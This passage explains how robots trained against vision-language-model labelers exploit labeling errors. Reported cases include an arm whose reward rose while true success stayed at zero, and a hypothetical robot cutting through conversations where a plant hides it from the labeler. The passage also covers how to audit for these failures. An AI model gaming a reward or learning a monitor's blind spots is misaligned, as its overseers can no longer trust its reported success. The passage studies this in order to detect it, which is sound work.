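Replacing a labeler with a better one can make a learned rule fit the labels worse. The learner found the rule "never pass between talkers, unless someone is carrying a box" because the old labeler reported false crossings near boxes. A new version without that fault gives correct labels, so the exception's only effect now is to permit real interruptions when someone is carrying a box. The exception was harmful before too, but it fitted the old labels.

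To check a model's labels when its version changes, an office can store the audit frames and the training clips, run every new version on both, and have people look at the labels that changed. If many did, the rule has to be learned again. The office can also keep using a fixed version, as long as it has the model's weights or the company keeps offering that version.

### When an agent trains against the rule

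People audit labels on a sample of ordinary scenes. But a robot trained to satisfy the rule doesn't stay in ordinary scenes, because training rewards it for reaching any situation that gets a good label, including mislabeled ones.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a VLM watched a simulated robot arm try to fit a nut and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. This judgment was the arm's only reward. Over training, the reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero. The VLM often reported success too early, and the arm learned to produce the situations that triggered these reports. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) simulated false positives and missed successes in a video game and found that false positives slowed learning more.

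Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the VLM's instruction before training. A second VLM sees the mistakes on a few recorded demonstrations and proposes a new wording, which the system keeps if it scores better on

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate.

True positives get a small weight because false positives matter much more. In a can-placing task, three demonstrations were enough to cut the false positive rate on the recordings from 26.1 percent to zero, though the true positive rate also fell, from 100 to 68.8 percent. Robots trained with the new wordings did up to 40 percentage points better in simulation. A real robot learning to put a lid on a pot did as well with them as with a hand-written test of success.

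Reading a predicate's definition can mislead a person checking it. One definition described a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper's position made it look red to the VLM, and this produced better labels than the correct color did. A person who checked that predicate by reading its definition would mark the color as a mistake and change it, making the labels worse.

For a prohibition such as G not p, the dangerous errors are missed crossings. Suppose the labeler catches 99 percent of ordinary crossings but misses those where a potted plant hides the robot's wheels. An audit of 300 crossings would find about three misses, and the labeler would look excellent. But a robot penalized for each detected crossing and rewarded for arriving early can learn to cut through conversations beside the plant. The labeler's true positive rate on that robot's crossings would then be close to zero,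 and a system that corrects for label errors, like that of Parac and colleagues, would be using the wrong error rates.

Planning without training has a milder form of the same effect. If the labeler misses 1 percent of forbidden paths and a planner considers 100 forbidden paths, the chance that at least one is labeled permitted is about 63 percent, assuming independent errors. The planner will take a mislabeled path if it is the shortest of those labeled permitted.

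People also have to audit the robot's own trips, both after training and after every further round of it. They should pick trips at random, regardless of what the labeler reported, because the crossings it missed are in trips it reported as polite. If they find no unreported crossing in 300 trips, the rate is below about 1 percent for that version of the robot, in that corridor, with that labeler. A position sensor would help to find suspicious trips as long as it isn't used in training, since the robot can also learn the blind spots of a sensor that feeds into its reward.
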